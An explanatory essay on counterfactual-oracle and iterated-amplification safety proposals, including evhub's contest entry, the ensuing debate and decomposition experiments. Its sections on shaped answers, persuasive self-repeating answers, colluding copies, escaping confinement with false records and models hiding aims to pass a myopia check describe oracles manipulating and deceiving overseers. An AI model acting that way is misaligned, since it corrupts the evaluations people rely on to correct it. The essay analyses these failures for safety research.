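Saunders worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, in a group that developed critiques, which use language models to spot mistakes in other language models. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries of texts. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that human writers had put in the summaries to mislead readers. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques.

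OpenAI researchers later extended this to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), evaluators preferred a model's critique to a human's in 63% of cases where the code contained naturally occurring errors, and the models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. Both projects have the same aim as the plan-criticism entry but lack its safeguard, because their critics write free text instead of choosing from a list.

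In 2026 anyone with access to a strong model could ask the question in "Bug Finder" almost word for word. Fernholz's *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* describes how Max Justicz, a security hobbyist, gave GPT-5.6 Sol some code in which he had once found a bug and asked for others "as bad or worse". Two hours later it had found a flaw that could let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a widely used operating system. Justicz spent about $5,000 finding several such flaws.

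Finding bugs suits these systems because people can verify each bug separately by making the program fail. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Cyber model had flagged 2,308 possible flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and, by the company's own count, reproduced 1,726 of them, about three in four, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities*. Volz and Freedman report in *AI helps find major security bug in Java* that the security start-up Calif used the same model to find a critical flaw in Java, a programming language that most large companies use. A plan to build safe AI can't be tested this way, because a fatal flaw in it may show only when somebody carries it out.

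Even for code, checking the answers is now a large part of the work. Mitchell (2026) recounts in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that the security firm Echo gave the same three open-source projects to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai. The models produced 446 findings. After Echo removed repeats, false alarms, documented behaviour and problems that no attacker could reach, 121 remained. Only one of these was found by all three models, another 20 were found by two models, and each of the other 100 was found by a single model.

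So little overlap suggests that all three models missed many flaws. If every flaw were equally easy to find and each model had found about 48, the overlaps would imply a total of roughly 300. This crude estimate bears on the oracle Dai had in mind, because experts can confirm that a bug is real and serious but not that it is the most serious one in the program.

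## Sub-questions that the oracle itself answers

Splitting a question works best when people can check each part before asking for the next, but they can't do this for most hard questions. evhub's entry in *Contest*, which applies a training method called iterated amplification to a counterfactual oracle, splits the question without such a check. After an erasure, a person answers the question with the oracle's help on smaller ones, and a program compares the person's answer with the oracle's hidden answer.

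### How iterated amplification works

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts from tasks too big for one person to do or judge, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Waiting to see which design works better would take about ten years. Engineers could train a system on something quicker to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but the system might learn to manipulate the people who give the ratings.

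Their method needs only a person who can split a task into easier pieces:

1. The person, H, receives a question and asks the model, X, a sub-question that would help to answer it.
2. H reads X's answer and asks another sub-question, up to a fixed number.
3. H uses the sub-answers to write an answer to the original question.
4. Engineers train X to predict that answer from the question alone, then start again with the improved X.

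X's first answers are random, so H can answer only questions that need no help, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X's answers to tackle slightly harder questions, which X learns next. The method can work even if H splits questions quite inefficiently, because H and several copies of X together only have to do a little better than X alone.

In one of the paper's test problems, a rule moves each of 64 items to a new place, and the question is where an item ends up after 32 moves. H asks where it will be after 16 moves, then where an item starting from that place will be after 16 more. A question about 16 moves splits into two about 8, and so on down to a single move, which H can look up. Working through the whole tree would take 32 look-ups. Once X can answer questions about 16 moves directly, H needs only two sub-questions.

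If the training worked perfectly, the model would match an enormous tree of people, each of whom answers a question by consulting others, who consult others in turn. Christiano calls this tree HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) notes that a model would match it exactly only with unlimited data, size and training time. The tree's safety depends on the people in it and how they answer. Its ability depends on whether people can always break a task that is too hard for them into easier ones. It couldn't solve any problem that needs an insight no division of work can reproduce.

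### evhub's entry

evhub writes M(Q) for the oracle's answer to a question Q. H(Q|M) is the answer a person gives when they can put any question except Q to the oracle. A program d, perhaps a language model, measures how far apart two answers are. After an erasure, the oracle's loss is

L = d(H(Q|M), M(Q))

The person never sees M(Q), and every sub-question has its own random draw. If a draw erases a sub-answer, a person answers that sub-question under the same rules.

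An oracle that predicts what a researcher would write in a month can't do better than that researcher. In evhub's entry, the person has the oracle's help, so the answer being predicted gets better as the oracle improves.

The program could instead reward the oracle for answers that the person approves of. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* predicts that this would teach a model faster in some cases, since judging an answer is usually easier than producing one. But this approach directly rewards the model for fooling the person. evhub's entry avoids this problem because the person answers without seeing the oracle's answer.

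### A tram line in two levels

Suppose a city asks what a new 10-kilometre tram line will cost over thirty years, and d is simply the difference between two figures. The oracle answers $700 million, and an erasure hides the answer. Anna, the person who now has to answer, asks the oracle three sub-questions:

- What will it cost to build the line?
- What will it cost to maintain it?
- What will the building work cost local businesses?

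The oracle answers $330 million, $240 million and $50 million. There is a 97% chance that no draw erases any of these answers. In that case, Anna adds them up and answers $620 million, so the oracle's loss on the city's question is 80.

Suppose a draw also erases the $330 million. Ben has to answer the building question, and asks the oracle how long the line is, what comparable lines cost per kilometre and how this line differs from them. The oracle answers 10 kilometres, $30 million, and a bridge that adds $60 million. Ben's answer is 10 × 30 + 60 = $360 million, so the oracle's loss on the building question is 30. The entry doesn't specify what Anna should read in this case, but Ben's figure is the natural choice. If she reads it, she answers $650 million, and the loss on the city's question is 50.

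Training on Ben's answer moves the oracle's building estimate from 330 towards 360. The next person in Anna's position who asks for the estimate gets the better figure without Ben's help, and training on that person's answer improves the oracle's total. The correction therefore takes two rounds of training to reach the top-level answer, and in most erasures only one person has to work.

The city gets an answer about the next thirty years that people can score in an afternoon, but the score never uses the real cost. If a lawsuit doubles the bill and neither Anna nor Ben thought of that risk, the oracle learns to leave lawsuits out too.

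### What an erasure costs

After an erasure, one person works on the question and asks b sub-questions. Each of these has a chance ε of needing a person too, who asks b more. If N is the average number of human sessions per erasure, then N = 1 + bεN, so

N = 1/(1 − bε)

With three sub-questions and ε at 1%, N is 1/(1 − 0.03), or about 1.03. If a session costs $500, the commitment costs about $5 per question on average.

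| Sub-questions per person | Sessions per erasure, ε = 1% | Sessions per erasure, ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.10 | 10 |
| 10 | 1.11 | No limit |

Raising ε gives the oracle more scored answers to learn from, but at 10% people can ask at most nine sub-questions per session. With ten, each session leads on average to one more, so the expected number of sessions is infinite. To ask ten or more, users would have to lower ε for sub-questions or stop splitting questions at a fixed level.

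### Answers shaped for the question above

Wei Dai asked whether it was safe to consult the oracle at all after an erasure. He worried that the oracle might shape its answer to a sub-question to make the answer to the main question easier to predict.

In the tram example, an honest reply about the building cost might be "between $300 million and $420 million, depending on the bridge". Anna could then settle on almost any total in a wide range, so her answer would be hard for the oracle to predict. If the reply is a firm "$345 million", she will add it to the other two figures. Suppose that, if Ben has to answer the question about the building cost, the honest reply has a loss of 10 and the firm reply has a loss of 20. Suppose also that the honest reply leads to a loss of 60 on the total, and the firm reply to a loss of 10.

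An oracle that cares only about the question in front of it gives the honest reply. One that cares about both losses compares them as follows, since Anna reads the reply in 99 cases out of 100 and a program scores it in the other one:

- Honest reply: 0.99 × 60 + 0.01 × 10 = 59.5
- Firm reply: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 20 = 10.1

The low erasure probability makes the temptation worse, because it gives the quality of the sub-answer hardly any weight.

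Paul Christiano replied that the oracle answers each question to do as well as possible on that question, so it doesn't matter if people ask it other questions during the evaluation. He added that if the oracle cares about more than the current question, every counterfactual scheme has a problem, with or without sub-questions. evhub agreed. Dai's worry therefore depends on the oracle caring about more than the current question, which would undermine the whole contest, but Christiano's reply does not show that this assumption is false.

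Dai then looked for ways in which nested questions might be worse than a series of separate ones. One involves an oracle that tries to do well on a fixed set of possible questions. He argued that in a nest, the oracle's answer to a sub-question directly improves its performance on the question above, whereas in a series, an answer can change which question comes next but can't improve performance on any particular question. Christiano wasn't convinced, because an answer in a series might also affect the outcome that the next question is about. Dai explained that he had assumed each question would come with a full record of earlier answers, so the oracle would take the changed world as given. He then realised that this assumption wasn't safe, because an oracle that escaped its confinement could supply a false record.

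His other argument involved what he called simulation warfare, which usually means that one system runs simulations of another, so that the second can't tell whether it is in a simulation whose creator will reward an answer that suits the creator. Dai thought an upper oracle could influence a lower one this way even if each cared only about its own question. Christiano pointed out that an oracle in a series might do the same to earlier ones before it had looked at its own question.

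Liam Donovan asked whether a different oracle could answer each sub-question. evhub said it could, but that this might not help. A system might care about its copies' rewards as much as its own, or only about its own, and it would be hard to tell which by testing it on the training questions.

Another possible defence is to hide the main question from the oracle. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) gives strict rules for this when a language model splits up a multiple-choice question. Each sub-question must contain all the facts needed to answer it and no others, and the model answers it in a fresh session that never includes the original question. In one example, the original question says that one of two coworkers is a woman, and the sub-question about engineering ability leaves this out. Such rules would make it harder for an oracle to shape its answers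 to serve the main question, but not impossible, because it could sometimes guess that question. For example, a question about the cost of building a tram line is probably part of one about the line's total cost.

### An answer that argues for itself

Another commenter described a failure that could happen even if the oracle had no wider aims. The oracle could answer every question with a convincing argument that the reader should give this same argument as their own answer. Anna would read it in the reply to a sub-question and repeat it, and the program would measure no distance between her answer and the hidden one.

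A low loss therefore does not guarantee a good answer. The best prediction of what Anna will write is the persuasive text if the sub-answers contain it, and an honest total if they are honest. Both outcomes get a perfect loss.

Questions that people answer without help counteract the persuasive text. Nobody reads a sub-answer when answering them, so an oracle that cares only about the current question does best by predicting an ordinary answer. The people one level up then get ordinary sub-answers, and the same holds at every level above. But the entry doesn't set a lowest level at which people must work alone.

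It also bans only the question Q itself. Anna could ask "What would a careful planner say the tram line will cost?" and copy the reply, and the loss would be close to zero whatever the figure. To prevent this, the rules would have to make each sub-question smaller than the one above it, for example by giving people at each level half as much time and text as those at the level above.

### Erasing the whole tree

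evhub's first answer to Dai was to give the oracle a reward only if the draws erased every answer in the tree. People would then read no sub-answers, so the oracle could not use them to influence anyone.

With three sub-questions each and three levels below the main question, the tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 questions, and people have to answer all of them. If each independently has a 1% chance of erasure, the chance that all 40 are erased is 10⁻⁸⁰. Nobody could train a system on a reward this rare, as evhub conceded, though an ideal reward maximiser would still answer well.

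A single draw for the whole tree would raise the chance to 1%, but Dai objected mainly to the amount of work. If each question had ten sub-questions and the tree went six levels below the main question, people would need 1,111,111 sessions, or more than 4,400 years of work at one day each. The users would run out of money or people long before finishing, so the oracle would be predicting the result of an abandoned project. Even the tree of 40 would cost $20,000 per erasure at $500 a session, or $200 per question instead of $5.

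evhub also suggested approximating a complete erasure by making erasures more likely with each sub-question, or by increasing the reward exponentially with the depth of the erasure. With separate 1% draws and 40 questions, the reward for a complete erasure would have to be around 10⁷⁸ times the reward for a single one before it dominated. Dai replied that the target itself was not worth approximating. Once people do all the work, the oracle only predicts what a group of people would write by themselves, and the users could ask for that directly, as in his entry about forum posts. evhub accepted the point.

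### A loss that adds up to zero

evhub then returned to the original loss, which works if the oracle cares only about the current question. That left the possibility that several copies would cooperate without communicating, with each one making people easier to predict for the sake of the others. To remove the benefit, evhub proposed subtracting from each loss the average distance on the other erased questions in the tree. If T is the set of erased questions and M′ is a copy of the oracle, then

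L(Q) = d(H(Q|M′), M(Q)) − (1/(|T| − 1)) · Σ d(H(Q′|M′), M′(Q′))

where the sum runs over every question Q′ in T except Q.

Suppose a tree has three erased questions with distances 10, 40 and 70. Their losses are 10 − 55 = −45, 40 − 40 = 0 and 70 − 25 = 45, which add up to zero. If the copies cooperate and halve every distance, the losses become −22.5, 0 and 22.5. The total is still zero, so the copies can't all gain at once.

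evhub wasn't sure that this worked, because the formula includes only erased questions. With three sub-questions and ε at 1%, 97% of erasures involve just one erased question. Then |T| − 1 is zero, and there is nothing to subtract.

evhub also pointed out a deeper weakness. The subtracted part does not depend on M(Q), the answer under evaluation. Engineers usually train a model by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model in whichever direction lowers the loss. Subtracting a constant doesn't change that direction, so training would produce exactly the same model as before. evhub concluded that training of this kind can't distinguish a system that cares about one question from a system that cares about many. Dai thought this important enough to investigate by itself.

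### What training selects

Christiano thought the whole exchange was doomed. As in his objection to the contest's set-up, he wanted people to reason from what training would find, and he didn't see how nesting made much difference.

His approach gives a more precise result for the tram example than either side's guesses about incentives. Suppose the engineers have a record that Anna answered $650 million after reading last week's sub-answers. They test many versions of the model and keep the one whose prediction is closest to that figure. A version that would have given Anna firmer sub-answers scores no better for it, because her answer is already recorded. So this training does not favour shaped answers, but it also doesn't penalise a version with wider aims, as long as that version predicts the recorded answers equally well.

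Other kinds of training might favour them. Christiano mentioned one that strengthens the internal steps the system took in rounds where its loss was lower than predicted. If a round covers the main question and its sub-questions together, such training could reward a sub-answer for making the total easy to predict.

He also doubted that the erasures were needed. Engineers normally collect data while people use the current model, then look for a version that best predicts those data. He said this process settles on a fixed point and asked why that was bad. In the example of the 26 companies, the harm is that the forecasts include their own effect, but no version is rewarded for causing it. Christiano wanted to get useful work from machine learning without introducing a powerful system that works against people, and by that standard an inflated forecast is a small problem. Armstrong wrote in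 *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* that this critique had improved his understanding of both Christiano's approach and his own.

If training doesn't settle what a model aims at, people have to check. Dai supposed that in ordinary iterated amplification, the person at each level would look inside the model and penalise unintended aims, though he didn't see how this could work at the lowest levels, where the overseers are not very smart. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* proposes that each time engineers update the version of the model that helps produce the training answers, a person inspect the model with help from an earlier version.

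The inspector would look for myopia, which here means choosing an answer by a fixed standard, such as its distance from what a person would say, and ignoring the answer's consequences. Myopia should be easier to verify than the absence of deception. A footnote in *An overview* repeats Dai's original worry that a model without myopia might simplify its answers, making them less useful, so that the person consulting it is easier to predict. The check could fail if the model becomes more capable than the versions it learned from or hides its aims. If engineers train the model to pass the check, it may learn only to look myopic.

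### A committee that can ask more questions

Dai's entry "Superintelligent Agents" splits up a task without nesting the questions. It asks a counterfactual oracle what a committee of people would recommend doing next, and a machine then carries out the predicted recommendation, which may be to ask the oracle another question. After an erasure, the committee meets, reads the earlier answers and makes a recommendation, which the scorer compares with the oracle's hidden prediction.

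Suppose the machine uses this scheme to evaluate the committee's list of ten candidate actions. The oracle predicts that the committee would ask about the result of the first action, so the machine asks that question and the oracle predicts the result. The machine repeats this for the other nine. It then asks what the committee would recommend if it knew the ten predicted results, and carries out the recommendation. This takes ten questions about what to ask, ten about results and one about the final choice. With ε at 1%, the chance of completing all 21 without an erasure is about 81%.

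Dai chose the name because the whole system behaves like an agent, even though each step only predicts people or events. The machine can complete in minutes what might take a committee weeks. Its skill at each step comes from the committee, but the predicted results may be far better than what the committee could work out itself.

The sequence avoids the nesting that worried Dai in evhub's entry. After an erasure, the committee reads only the oracle's earlier answers, and if it wants more information, it can recommend another question instead of asking one. The scorer can therefore finish with one question before the machine asks the next, as Armstrong's rule of one run per episode requires. For the tram question, the committee could recommend questions about building, maintenance and disruption in turn before recommending a total. Dai added that the committee could also choose to run evhub's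 scheme, if that worked.

The machine acts on each prediction without anyone reading it. If the oracle wrongly predicts that an action will be harmless, the mistake carries over into the next prediction, and the machine may take the action. An erasure at a later step wouldn't necessarily reveal the mistake, because the real committee would read the same wrong prediction.

### Early experiments on splitting questions

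All of these schemes assume that people can split hard questions into easier ones. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested only the training method, using a short program instead of a person to split the questions. Their five artificial problems included the one about the moves and another about the shortest route between two points in a network.

The model learned all five almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. It consulted the splitting program between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the problem, while the model trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. A person who only has to show how to split questions therefore does far less work than one who has to answer them all. But Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments give no evidence on whether people can split interesting real-world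 tasks.

The research organisation Ought (2020), with a team that included William Saunders, ran an experiment with human participants. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote true and false claims about them. They had to be at least 90% sure whether each claim was true. For each claim, one expert built a small tree of supporting sub-claims and quotations, and another added quotations against it. Participants who had not read the review then judged one step each, without seeing the rest of the tree. A claim passed only if all its steps did.

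Ought analysed 2,722 judgements on 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. Participants who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two levels of support, the method classified 69% of the claims correctly. It accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected the other 14 true ones. Ought chose the cut-off points after seeing the results, and other settings gave accuracies between 55% and 67%. It also couldn't show that two levels worked better than one.

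One mistake involved a false claim that a film was about high-school activists, supported by quotations that called the activists "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, which was clear from remarks scattered through the review but not from any short quotation. In other trees, each sub-claim was true, but participants didn't notice that an essential piece of evidence was missing. Anna could make the same mistake in evhub's scheme if the oracle answered her three questions correctly but she forgot to ask a necessary fourth.

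Mistakes in single steps also add up. The research group EleutherAI had OpenAI's language model GPT-3 answer arithmetic problems with nested brackets, either in one go or by working through the brackets one step at a time.

| Levels of brackets | Correct in one go | Correct step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 66.35% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 39.45% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 17.2% |

Splitting helped greatly at every level, but accuracy still fell quickly, because one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. Even if each question at the lowest level had a 99% chance of being answered correctly, an answer that depended on 27 of them would have all 27 right only 76% of the time.

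### Splitting with newer models

Splitting a question can make a model's reasoning easier to trust even if it does not make the answer more accurate. Researchers had found that a language model's written reasoning often has little influence on its answer, which may stay the same when the reasoning is cut short or has mistakes added to it. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested splitting as a remedy in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. The model answered 72.8% of questions correctly without reasoning, 86.0% with ordinary written reasoning, 85.6% when it split each question but kept everything in one text, and 81.8% when separate sessions answered the sub-questions. Isolating the parts, as evhub's scheme also does, lowered accuracy by about four points.

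Debate is a related method in which AI systems argue for competing answers before a judge. A debater defending one side answers the sub-questions, rather than an independent copy of the model as in iterated amplification. Judges usually see the whole debate, unlike Ought's participants. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) say in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* that there has still been limited practical testing of debate and of a method in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems.

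In their own trial, Xu and colleagues used 191 questions about which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had been least confident. The model split each question into about nine parts, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. People answered the parts on which its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total. GPT-5-mini then combined everything into a final answer.

| Type of question | Change in accuracy from splitting |
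|---|---|
| Reading long texts | +25 points |
| Very hard academic questions | +18 points |
| Facts that need a web search | +10 points |
| Detecting deception | 0 |
| Graduate-level science | −41.7 points |

For questions on long texts, people answered only 0.5% of the parts, so the biggest gain must have come almost entirely from the model's own work. The figures for reading, web search and science each rest on 30 questions or fewer. Over the full test set of 952 questions, the model alone was 68.9% accurate, and people's help on the uncertain questions raised this to 69.2%, a difference too small for the study to detect. The participants were not experts, and Xu and colleagues think experts might do much better, especially on the science questions.

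The questions about deception asked people to judge whether an AI system in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. People answered sub-questions that GPT-5-mini wrote about the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice. None of the sub-questions was about whether the AI was deceiving anyone.
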